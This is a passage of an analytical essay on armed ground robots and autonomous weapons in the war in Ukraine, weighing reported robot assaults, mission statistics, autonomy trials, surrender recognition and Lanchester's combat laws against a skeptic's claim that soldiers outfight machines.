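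It is impossible to say how much of the gain was due to robots, because armored vehicles also drove the infantry close to the Russian lines, jammers kept Russian drones away, and months of strikes had already damaged the Russian artillery and supply lines. The corps' own spokesperson said that "wars are won by the infantry" and that the robots go first to protect it. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, the retired general Mick Ryan (2026) likewise describes robots that joined infantry and armor without replacing them.

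RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) credits the robots in the Vivaldi operation with about 15,700 missions, but that figure is probably wrong. It nearly matches the 15,729 missions that the defense ministry reported for the whole country in the first 20 days of August, according to Censor.NET's *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

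### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest reported attack by ground robots took place in the same area two weeks after Vivaldi ended, and the news came from the Russian side. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), a pro-Russian blogger circulated footage by November 1, and four days later a Russian military channel said that twenty of the robots carried grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. A Ukrainian website, working from the Russian material, dated the fight to October 28.

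According to the Russian channel, Russian scouts detected the robots, and drones then stopped the attack by ramming them or dropping munitions on them. Pro-Russian sources say all 28 robots were destroyed. By November 6 the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones had also taken part.

Channel 24 nevertheless presented the attack as a victory, on the grounds that it set a precedent and no Ukrainian infantryman died. That description is generous, since the attack captured nothing, as far as anyone has reported. Axe (2026) concludes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won this time.

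The defeat is evidence that robots cannot yet take positions whenever an army sends enough of them. But it gives little support to the skeptics, because other machines stopped the robots, and none of these reports mentions a Russian infantryman outfighting one.

Russia has also used armed ground robots. The Ukrainian magazine Focus reports in *Без жодного піхотинця* ("Without a single infantryman") that Russian troops used tracked robots with grenade launchers to support assaults near Avdiivka in March 2024. The magazine found no confirmed Russian attack with dozens of robots at once.

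### How many of the missions are combat?

These attacks are a tiny part of what ground robots do in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) compares that month with November 2025, when there were about 2,900. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) ("Ukraine's forces carry out over 30,000 ground robot missions for the first time") lists the months of 2026 up to October:

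| Month | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The early growth came mainly from more units getting robots. The number of units using them rose from 67 in November to 167 in March, while the average number of missions per unit rose from about 43 a month to 54.

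The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that robots attack, scout and lay mines, but that the vast majority of their missions are simple supply runs. The ministry's announcement of the March missions called them "combat and logistical", and the tasks it listed were delivering ammunition, other supply work and evacuating the wounded. In August the ministry counted the same 9,072 missions under logistics and evacuation alone, and it put the October record under the same heading. Deccan Herald described all of the March missions as the work of robots with explosives, guns or rockets, which would mean 300 armed missions a day and is almost certainly a mistake.

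The monthly totals don't list attacks separately, but NC13's record suggests that they are a small share of missions. Ukrainian robots completed about a thousand supply and evacuation missions a day in October. NC13, whose purpose is to attack, had only just passed a total of 100 by the middle of April.

Units have a reason to report as many missions as they can, because each one earns points they can exchange for equipment. The ministry says it verifies every mission, which limits exaggeration but probably doesn't stop a unit from splitting one long delivery into two short ones.

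Supply runs show that robots can do work that used to put soldiers under fire, but they don't show whether a robot can beat a soldier. Some of that work is hard. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a robot that fetched a wounded Ukrainian from 64 kilometers inside Russian-held territory. It came back despite repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast, and the man survived.

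### How long does a robot last?

Rescues like that one depend heavily on luck. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, a soldier named Eugene describes a successful evacuation along a road where nobody could stay in the open. He reckons that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

According to Deccan Herald, most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the Russians find and destroy them. They are slower than small aerial drones and easier to see. Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine who operated bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan, writes for the Modern War Institute that Russian drones destroy most ground robots, and that using the robots under fire is far harder than it looks in popular videos.

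The one-day figure cannot easily apply to all of them. Rivero reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, and by August 2026 the defense ministry had signed contracts for another 22,000. The robots completed about 171,000 missions between January and October. Even if the army had received and lost all 37,000 by then, each would have completed

171,000 / 37,000 ≈ 4.6 missions

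on average. Units also bought some robots themselves, which would lower the result slightly. The figure of one day therefore probably describes robots that stay at the front, or that go there to explode, better than those that drive to the front and back with supplies.

Claims about losses are less reliable than mission counts. *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes a drone commander who says his division's crews destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian ground robots in November, most of them carrying supplies. Ukraine's figures for Russian losses conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim but notes that the General Staff's count for the whole war since 2022 is only 3,213. Unless the higher figure includes robots that Ukrainian drones hit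 but did not destroy, which it may, at least one of the two is wrong.

### One robot for 45 days

A robot that lasts a day can't hold ground for long. After robots clear a trench, soldiers have to move in to hold it, or at least to change their batteries, as Deccan Herald puts it. The main counterevidence is a story about one Ukrainian robot with a machine gun that supposedly held a position for 45 days.

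The story first appeared in November 2025, when Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) reported an interview by the robot's manufacturer with Mykola Zinkevych, the commander of NC13. A month later ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, published an official version, *Our terminator* (2025). It stated that the robot had been on combat duty for 45 consecutive days and had stopped every Russian attempt to break through, with no Ukrainian deaths.

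Zinkevych gave a more modest account in January, in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russian troops*. He confirmed that no soldiers were at the position with the robot, but said it served several positions, going wherever the local command post asked for it. Every two days it drove back to a crew about four kilometers behind the front, who recharged it, loaded more ammunition and checked the gun. This took four hours at first, and two once the unit had bought spare batteries. At first, then, the robot was away at least a twelfth of the time, not counting the drive. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it instead went forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening.

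The robot also depended on aerial drones. A spokesperson for the corps says in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that drones watched the area continuously and found the targets, and that the robot's operator fired only after the drones had confirmed a threat. The article dates the mission to the summer of 2025. Business Insider dates it to December, which cannot be right because Zinkevych had already described the mission in November.

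Even with these corrections, the claim is impressive. For six weeks, one robot did a job at a dangerous crossroads that would otherwise have required infantry. It had regular servicing and drones overhead, so it did not stay in one place for 45 days without help. It is also unclear how hard the Russians tried to get through, because no Russian account has come to light and Zinkevych did not give the number of attacks. A robot with a machine gun can stop people from crossing a road, but it can't search the cellars for a man who crossed in the night. Zinkevych told the manufacturer that such robots support infantry and reduce its workload.

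### Did skill decide these fights?

The Russians in the bunker were presumably about as good at close combat as other infantrymen, but they never got to use that skill, because thirty kilograms of explosives had destroyed the entrance and another thirty were outside. Soldiers have lost to machines that could barely cross a muddy field, so the fifth step of the skeptics' argument is false as a general rule.

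Ukrainian officers say the winning side needed skilled operators and planners. Lieutenant Volodymyr Dehtyarov of the Khartiia Corps told Deccan Herald's reporters that the result always depends on "how well the commander, staff and operators are trained". This is a good argument against the idea that robots win wars by themselves, but it doesn't support the claim about embodied skill, because Kopach's drivers attacked the school from a city far from the front, where they didn't need balance, stamina or a steady hand with a rifle.

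Surprise also helped the robots. The Russians at Lyptsi had never faced such an attack, and in July 2026 Russian soldiers did not know what was shooting at them. Soldiers who expect ground robots may do better, and near Lyman in October the Russians detected the robots in time. But that is a single failed attack, described only by the side that won, which is too little to establish a trend.

Nearly all the reports of success come from the units that carried out the attacks or from the company that made the robot. Ukraine is looking for allies and for buyers for its weapons, and President Zelensky publicized the summer 2025 surrender in a promotional video nine months later. Units seldom publicize their failures, so the published cases don't show how often robot attacks succeed. They are much better evidence that such attacks can succeed, since a single genuine surrender is enough to prove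 it.

Russia, by contrast, would have good reason to publicize it if its infantry regularly beat ground robots through skill or improvisation. The Russian reports about Lyman and Kharkiv credit drones instead, although the officer who spoke to TASS commands a drone unit and would naturally praise his own crews.

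## How much of the fighting can a machine do without a human operator?

People steered the ground robots that attacked Russian positions in Ukraine. Because a person supplies the judgment, a remote-controlled robot's victories do not show that anyone has automated combat skill. A skeptic can fairly say that people using an unfamiliar weapon beat the Russian soldiers.

The victories do show that the skilled person need not be present. An operator far behind the front still needs judgment and has to improvise when a vehicle gets stuck. Success by remote control therefore refutes the skeptics' claim that the winner needs a soldier's body, but it does not address their claim about improvisation. Testing that claim would require a machine that fights without an operator.

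Autonomy comes in degrees, because a fight on the ground consists of several tasks and software can take over one without the others.

| Task | State of automation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moving | Some long-range drones navigate alone. People steer most ground robots in combat, though some vehicles drive themselves in exercises. |
| Finding the enemy | Software picks out possible targets from video in combat. |
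| Identifying him | Software recognizes military equipment, with many errors. People are harder to classify. |
| Deciding to fire | Usually a person, but some drones select and attack targets alone. |
| Aiming | Common in attack drones and in use on some anti-aircraft guns. |
| Reacting to surprise | Mostly a person, except for small problems such as an obstacle in the road. |
| Accepting surrender | A person. |

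### The weak point of remote control

An operator can't control a robot once he loses contact with it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) treats this loss of contact as one of the main obstacles to using ground robots as infantry. Jamming, bad weather and hills can all interrupt a radio link. A fiber-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground may cut it.

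The link also has to carry a lot of data, since an operator needs clear video to decide whether to shoot. Meanwhile the enemy is looking for the transmitter. Even with a perfect connection, the operator sees everything slightly late. If the total delay is t and the robot is moving at speed v, it travels

vt

before his reaction has any effect. At 5 meters per second with half a second's delay, that is 2.5 meters, which is enough to put a vehicle in a ditch.

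A link can fail without enemy interference. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, disrupted Ukrainian crews who were hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). These were air defense missions, but a ground robot that depended on the same service would have had the same weakness.

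Remote control doesn't greatly reduce the number of people needed either. At Lyptsi, each of the roughly 30 drones had its own pilot. RAND notes that the main gain is safety, because the operator survives when the robot is destroyed.

Autonomy would solve both problems, but a robot needs computing power to cross a battlefield on its own. Putting that computing power on board makes the robot more expensive and complicated, and putting it elsewhere means the robot needs a link again. RAND's commentary concludes that robots will mostly support infantry for the foreseeable future. According to the commentary, ground robots increasingly have some autonomy for specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, but not for driving themselves.

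### Driving across country

Autonomous driving has advanced further in American trials than in the war. Between 2021 and early 2026, DARPA's RACER program developed software to drive vehicles off-road. At a test in California in March 2023, its vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to HSToday. They averaged 10 miles an hour and reached a top speed of about 25.

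The next test, in Texas late that year, resembled war more closely because the teams had never seen the area or practiced there. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports over 30 successful runs with nobody on board, among trees, ditches and creek crossings. The vehicles covered more than 150 miles at up to 30 miles an hour, and did as well at night as by day.

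DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that by the end of the program, the vehicles needed neither GPS nor a premade map, and engineers could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. In October 2025, army engineers used a large tracked version to demonstrate clearing a path through a minefield with a rocket-launched explosive line.

Neither of DARPA's accounts reports how often people had to step in, but two research papers from 2026 do. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which software drove a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a snowy 1.4-kilometer course, with a safety operator ready to take over. The software builds a map from a camera and a laser scanner, and a neural network fills in the parts hidden from the sensors, such as the ground behind a bush. The network also estimates how difficult each patch of ground would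 be to cross and how fast the vehicle can safely cross it. It learned to do this from about four hours of expert driving, without anyone labeling the terrain, so this is another skill that passed from people to a machine without a written rule.

Triest and colleagues compared four versions, whose average speeds ranged from 4.3 to 5.2 meters per second (about 16 to 19 kilometers an hour). The version that did not fill in hidden ground was the slowest and needed four interventions. It once got stuck after driving into vegetation it could not see. The best version needed one intervention and hit nothing.

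What set the best version apart was how it handled doubt. For each patch of ground, the network estimates a range of possible costs, C, and the cautious planner uses the average of the worst ones:

E[C | C is among the worst outcomes]

Suppose an unfamiliar object has an 80% chance of being soft grass, with a penalty of 1 for driving into it, and a 20% chance of being solid, with a penalty of 10. The rough ground beside it has a certain penalty of 4. A planner that minimizes the average penalty drives straight at the object, because its average is only 2.8. A more cautious planner that minimizes the average of the worst fifth of outcomes goes around, because that average is 10 for the object.

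Traffic cones served as the unfamiliar object on the course because the training drives had not included any. The ordinary version of the network planned a path through them, while the cautious version steered onto the grass. The cautious version was slightly slower, at 4.5 meters per second instead of 4.8. A machine can thus respond sensibly to an object it cannot identify, as long as it can detect that the object is unfamiliar.

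*High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes 48 runs up a hill and along a bumpy ridge in Michigan at 4 to 5.5 meters per second. The safety driver took over once, when the vehicle slid off line after the ridge and headed for some trees. A run at 5 meters per second lasted about 25 seconds, so all 48 together covered roughly 6 kilometers. One takeover in 6 kilometers is a lower rate than one in 1.4, but this vehicle had a much easier job. A drone had scanned the terrain beforehand, people had marked the obstacles, and a corrected satellite signal, which an enemy would jam, gave the vehicle its position to within a few centimeters. In simulated runs on the same hill, success rates were low at the top speeds, near 10 meters per second.

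Soldiers have begun to rely on such vehicles in exercises. In early 2026, a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division used four self-driving vehicles made by Overland AI, a company that grew out of RACER research. The Modern War Institute's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* reports that the vehicles made more than 50 supply runs, several longer than nine kilometers, and roughly halved the time it took to distribute supplies on the drop zone. On one eight-kilometer run contested by the simulated enemy, a vehicle reached a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food.

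The senior enlisted soldier in the brigade's support battalion co-wrote the article and wants the army to buy more of the vehicles, but he concedes that it is still unclear how well they perform in mud, deep ruts and thick woods. *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight* (Axios, 2026) reports that several people at the exercise said they had yet to see one tip over.

Machines can therefore now drive over rough ground well enough to be useful, at about the speed of a cyclist. They still need occasional rescue, and these trials did not test them under live fire. A soldier on foot can climb, jump and wade where wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot go.

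### Finding the enemy and knowing who he is

Automatic target recognition is software that searches video for things worth attacking. The clearest sign of how far it has spread is the Hornet, a loitering munition, meaning a drone that searches an area before diving onto a target. The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target by itself. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI for guidance and targeting.

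This goes beyond the autonomy described in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, where AI helps with recognition, tracking and navigation but typically does not find, select and attack a target entirely by itself. Russia is also moving toward greater autonomy. On December 2, 2026, it struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones, and some of its designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska.

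It is much less clear how well the software recognizes things. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in December that it still makes a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

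Even a good detector makes many mistakes where most people are not enemies. Let p be the share of people in an area who are enemy soldiers, s the chance that the software flags a soldier, and f the chance that it flags a civilian. The chance that a flagged person is really a soldier is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the software flags 95% of soldiers and 5% of civilians. In a trench where 99 people in 100 are soldiers, almost everyone it flags is a soldier. In a village where only 10 in 100 are soldiers, about a third of the people the same software flags are civilians, which makes it unusable there.

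Armies have mostly avoided using autonomous weapons in villages. They typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. These targets have distinctive shapes or signals, are always military, and are usually away from civilians. An infantryman in a building has none of these features, so success against missiles, radars and warships is weak evidence that a robot could do the job of a soldier fighting him.

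### The last stretch

Software has taken over aiming more completely than any other part of the fight. In terminal guidance, an operator typically picks a target in the drone's video, and the software keeps the drone on course for the final approach. If jamming breaks the link to the operator during those last seconds, the attack continues. Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using terminal guidance on a large scale in short-range FPV drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

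The software can also help a drone navigate. Ukraine's defense ministry describes drones that compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images when they have no reliable satellite navigation (*How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, Euromaidan Press, 2026). Near the target, these drones switch from manual to autonomous control.

Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary remote-controlled ones. If a pilot needed five drones on average to hit a target once, guidance would cut that to fewer than two. The comparison may overstate the benefit of guidance, since units could save their guided drones for the targets that suit them. One pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly against vehicles moving over uneven ground.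 Ukraine's mass use of guided drones suggests that the technology has since improved, or that it is good enough for slower targets.

Guns are becoming automated too. Ukraine has automatic turrets that identify and shoot down drones using computer vision. A soldier said that one of them brought down a Geran attack drone with about 50 rounds, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* ("Russia increasingly uses artificial intelligence in the drone war"). Ground robots have been slower to change. In an American exercise in April 2026, a person still remotely operated the heavy machine gun on a robot, as a photograph in DefenseScoop's *Army looking toward autonomous robots to recover its downed vehicles* shows.

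Machines could keep a weapon on a moving target before they had most of the judgment that goes with it. This is awkward for the skeptics' argument, because tracking a target this way is a bodily skill that takes a soldier long practice, and few good shots could explain how they do it.

### Deciding to fire

A machine needs no intelligence to fire without a human's permission. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons because whoever steps on one sets it off, and no person chooses the victim. It is harder to build a machine that fires at the right person at the right moment.

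Armies have so far kept people in charge of most such decisions. The US military requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and China's defense ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should stay under human control, according to The Indian Express. But speed is a reason to leave people out. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

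In 2020, SESU, a program run by DARPA and the US Army, used simulations to explore the drawbacks of human control. Real soldiers commanded virtual swarms of drones and ground robots in a simulated company-sized unit of 200 to 300 soldiers. The robots could organize themselves, recognize threats and deal with them, but the soldiers constantly wanted to interrupt.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* says the interruptions slowed these units enough that they lost to companies with less human involvement. The original report, Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, is less definite. It quotes an anonymous expert from the program warning that "if we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose", but gives no count of wins and losses.

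The expert's reasoning is easy to follow. A robot that has to send a picture, wait for someone to study it and receive permission will shoot later than one that doesn't. The delay grows when one person supervises many machines. If n robots each ask for permission r times a minute, and each answer takes t seconds, the unit needs at least

nrt/60

people who do nothing but answer. Thirty robots asking once a minute, with ten seconds for each answer, would occupy five people. In an ambush all 30 might ask at once, and the last would wait a minute even with all five at work.

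Still, the simulations probably exaggerate the case for reducing human supervision. Breaking Defense describes the simulated world as radically simplified, and AI could not yet do in reality what it did there. When the software nearly always recognizes its targets correctly, as it did in the simulation, a human check adds delay and prevents few mistakes, but in a real village that check might save a third of the people the robot would otherwise shoot by mistake, or stop it from shooting its own side. The trials also compared closely supervised robots with less supervised ones, so they don't show how either would do against soldiers without robots.

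The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opposes autonomous weapons, told New Scientist that partial human oversight would disappear almost immediately under the pressure of war. As a precedent, the strategist Peter W. Singer noted that the United States objected to Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but adopted it against Japan after Pearl Harbor.

### When the plan fails

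A person still deals with most surprises. When the all-terrain vehicle got stuck in the snow, the safety operator drove it past the obstacle and then returned control to the software. That is reasonable for a supply run, which can wait a few minutes. A robot stuck in a doorway under fire may not have that long, and the jamming that made autonomy necessary would also keep the operator from helping.

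According to an expert interviewed by UNN, one reason to expect operators to remain is that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometers alone might make an error on the way and threaten its own side or civilians. He would have a person guide the drone to the target area and only then let it search alone.

Some army scientists quoted by Breaking Defense were more hopeful about machines' inventiveness. One researcher's team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights, and a senior scientist described AI discovering "very tricky and interesting tactics" that people had not thought of. Most such ideas fail, but software can try so many that a few turn out to be brilliant. The machine finds these tactics beforehand, in simulations where failure does no harm, whereas the skeptics' soldier has to find his during the fight, with only one try.

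An exercise against people who are trying to win would be a better test. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy at the army's National Training Center sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance against American units. A sergeant said the vehicles were "working very well for what we need", but DARPA does not report how many the American units caught or how the vehicles behaved when caught.

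### A man with his hands up

Recognizing surrender is the hardest of these tasks to automate. The laws of war forbid attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenseless because of wounds or unconsciousness. The ICRC argues that a machine cannot reliably recognize such people, because the meaning of their behavior depends on context and intent.

There is no agreed way to surrender. Even a white flag is ambiguous. France and Belgium, among others, take it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. Similar movements can also mean opposite things. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it to his shoulder. A badly wounded man may wave his arms incoherently from pain, or crawl toward the enemy's lines in search of a medic.

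A soldier can also go from being a lawful target to a protected person within seconds. Whoever switches on an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether all its attacks will be lawful, without knowing whom it will meet or what they will be doing. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

These are legal arguments, and the ICRC does not support them with tests of machines. None of the trials of driving, guidance or target recognition described above measured how often a system recognizes surrender, so the claim that machines can't do it is plausible but untested. The ICRC also admits that such judgments are already complex for people, so a fair test would compare a machine with frightened soldiers, who sometimes make mistakes.

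The task requires something close to collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. An army could try to avoid the need for it by announcing a fixed procedure, such as promising safety to anyone who leaves his weapon and walks along a marked path. A machine could check that much more easily than it could read a gesture. But a man with a shattered leg couldn't follow the procedure, nor could someone who had never heard of it.

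A robot does have one advantage here, which is that it can afford to wait. Let q be the chance that a man is surrendering, W the harm done by killing him if he is, and H the harm he will do if he is not and the robot holds its fire. Waiting does less expected harm when

q > H / (H + W)

If a soldier's own life is at stake and he values the other man's life as much as his own, he should wait only if surrender is more likely than not. If the man can destroy only a robot, and the army values the robot at a hundredth of a life, the robot should wait whenever the chance of surrender is above about 1%. A robot with poor judgment that is instructed to wait might therefore kill fewer surrendering men than a nervous soldier would. The law sets its own limits and does not let an army trade lives for equipment, but the calculation shows that better recognition is only one way to reduce mistakes.

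Patience has military disadvantages, however. Enemies would learn that a raised hand stops the robot and use the gesture to get close. If the robot is protecting soldiers, H also includes their lives. An army that needs to act quickly might prefer a robot that shoots instead of waiting.

An attacker that refused to accept surrender would lose one way to win. The Russians who surrendered with a cardboard sign gave up their bunker without a fight inside it. Software can read a handwritten sign, but the operator also had to believe it and hold back the second robot's explosives. If the Russians had expected the second robot to explode whatever they did, they would have had no reason to stop fighting.

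## If a soldier would win one against one, does that decide a battle?

Suppose the skeptics are right about the duel, and a soldier who meets a robot alone in a corridor wins three times out of four. This is not enough to establish step 5 of their argument, because an army does not have to send in its robots one at a time. Whether a few good fighters can beat many poor ones depends largely on how many can fight at once.

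### Lanchester's two laws

The mathematics of this question goes back to *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), in which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester contrasted ancient battles with modern ones. In a line of men with swords, each man fights roughly one opponent, and a general who sends twice as many men to one part of the field cannot fit more of them into the front rank. With rifles, several men can shoot at the same opponent, so each man in the smaller force comes under more fire than each man in the larger one.

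Let S be the number of soldiers still fighting and R the number of robots. If everyone can shoot at everyone, each side loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dS/dt = −aR

dR/dt = −bS

Here a is the number of soldiers that one robot puts out of action per minute, and b is the number of robots that one soldier does. Both bS² and aR² then shrink at the same rate, 2abSR, so the difference between them never changes:

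bS² − aR² = constant

Under what Lanchester called the N-square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number, and the side that starts with the greater strength wins. Doubling each fighter's effectiveness doubles the force's strength, while doubling the number of fighters quadruples it, because extra fighters both shoot at the enemy and give the enemy more targets to deal with.

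When a battle breaks up into duels, each side loses fighters in a fixed proportion to the other, and the constant quantity is

bS − aR

This is the linear law, under which skill and numbers count equally. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the same law holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, because a larger force presents more targets.

Both laws assume that all fighters on one side are equally good, that nobody runs away or surrenders, and that no reinforcements arrive. The square law also assumes that every fighter has a target in range and moves on to another as soon as he hits it.

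### A hundred soldiers against two hundred robots

Take 100 soldiers, each three times as effective as a robot, against 200 robots.

| | Everyone can fire at everyone | The fight breaks into duels |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' strength | 3 × 100² = 30,000 | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Robots' strength | 200² = 40,000 | 200 |
| Result | Robots win with 100 left | Soldiers win with about 33 left |

In the first case the robots have 10,000 to spare, which is 100², so 100 robots survive. In the second the soldiers have 100 to spare, and each soldier counts for three, so about 33 soldiers survive. To match twice as many robots, the soldiers would have to be four times as effective as the robots in the open, but only twice as effective in duels. The skeptic's argument is therefore stronger for fighting in tunnels and rooms than in a field.

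Good tactics can help the soldiers use some of that advantage. MacKay works through a battle with the same ratios in which the smaller side fights its enemy one half at a time. The 100 soldiers would beat the first 100 robots with about 82 soldiers left, then beat the second 100 with about 58 left. MacKay also suggests hiding tanks or guns just inside the edge of a wood, so that they can aim while the enemy has to fire blindly, though robots can hide too.

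In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested how terrain affects a fight between a few strong fighters and many weaker ones. In the video game Age of Empires II, a small group of knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, while nine knights could kill up to 70 where water kept the swordsmen from surrounding them. The biologists then put 20 Australian meat ants in a box with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose a duel with a meat ant. Fewer meat ants died when narrow wooden strips divided the floor.

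Ants have no guns, so the experiment also suggests that close combat is not always a series of one-on-one fights. On open ground, several small ants can grab one large one, and several robots could do the same to a soldier unless he stood in a narrow doorway.

### Do real battles follow the laws?

Lanchester admitted that his equations left out morale, leadership and luck, but he argued that generals and newspapers count troops anyway, and that anyone who takes such counts seriously has already accepted some mathematics.

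In 1954 an analyst named Engel verified the square law with data from the battle of Iwo Jima. According to Stymfal (2022), it then became the usual way to estimate losses in large modern battles. But when Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, compared the basic laws with daily records from those two Second World War battles, none fit particularly well and none was consistently better than the others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tested the conventional equations on Kursk and Iwo Jima and found that they often did worse than guessing the average.

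*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews the earlier results. For Kursk, Lucas and Turkes found that none of the laws explained more than about a tenth of the daily variation in losses. When another analysis counted only the troops fighting each day, the linear law explained 62% of the variation and the square law 29%. That favors the skeptics slightly, since Kursk was a tank battle on fairly open ground, where one would expect numbers to matter most.

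Pincombe and colleagues also found a reason for the poor fit. Over most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers present. The laws assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots. A force of robots might fit that assumption better because robots don't take cover out of fear, though they also run out of ammunition.

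MacKay is not surprised that the fit is bad. Nobody keeps accurate daily records when two armies simply slaughter each other, as in the square law, so a battle with good records was probably a series of small engagements. Lanchester meant the law to describe fights between aircraft, but it does not seem to work there either. Horwood, MacKay and Price show this with data from several air campaigns, and also show that attackers and defenders fare differently.

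The figures of 100 robots and 33 soldiers show that step 5 is a bad inference, since the same soldiers with the same skill can win or lose depending on how the fight is arranged. The figures are not forecasts, and they give no grounds for confidence that robots would win by outnumbering the soldiers. Anyone who expects that is relying on a law that real battles have mostly failed to confirm.

### Three robots for every soldier

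The laws also leave out replacements. If soldiers win three duels out of four, the robots' side loses three machines for every soldier it kills. Another 100 robots would kill the 33 soldiers who survive the fight in the tunnels, but all 100 robots would be destroyed. Over a long war, the outcome depends on whether one side can build three robots more easily than the other can replace one soldier.

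Three Phantom MK-1 humanoids would cost about $450,000. Three of the $25,000 civilian models would cost $75,000, though they would probably lose more than three duels out of four. The cost of a soldier is harder to estimate. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, lists training, housing, food, clothing, pay, medical treatment and insurance, and points out that machines also cost money to test, upgrade, fuel and maintain. A poor country may find soldiers cheaper because it doesn't have to buy expensive machines up front.

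Time is probably a bigger constraint than money. A government can call up adults quickly, but training them takes months, and raising more takes about 18 years. A factory can keep making robots. But current production is small for this purpose. At three robots per soldier, the 15,000 ground robots that Ukrainian industry delivered in 2025 could wear down 5,000 men, a small part of either army in that war.

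Small aerial drones are far cheaper. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) reports that soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division build their own for about $750 each, without night vision or automatic guidance. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands the brigade, thinks of them as artillery shells. He would like 1,000 a week, and estimates that at that rate the whole army would need about two million a year, which would cost $1.5 billion at $750 each. Bell says the army cannot produce that many in its own workshops.

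Herr expects the Pentagon's habits to get in the way. It prefers capable, expensive machines, and each new type of aircraft costs more than the last, so it buys fewer. Lanchester's laws show what this preference costs. Suppose an army replaces its robots with half as many that are twice as good. Under the linear law its strength stays the same, but under the square law it falls by half, because

2 × (½)² = ½

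An army that bought robots in order to outnumber its enemy could throw the advantage away by improving them.

### Infantry with robots against infantry without

No army has to choose between soldiers and robots. MacKay shows that under the square law, the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness multiplied by the square of its total number. If the 100 soldiers in the example had 100 robots of their own, the average effectiveness would be 2 and the strength

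2 × 200² = 80,000

compared with 30,000 for the soldiers alone. They would beat the 200 enemy robots and still have about 71 soldiers and 71 robots. This assumes that the enemy spreads his fire evenly over men and machines. If he could pick out the soldiers, they would gain less.

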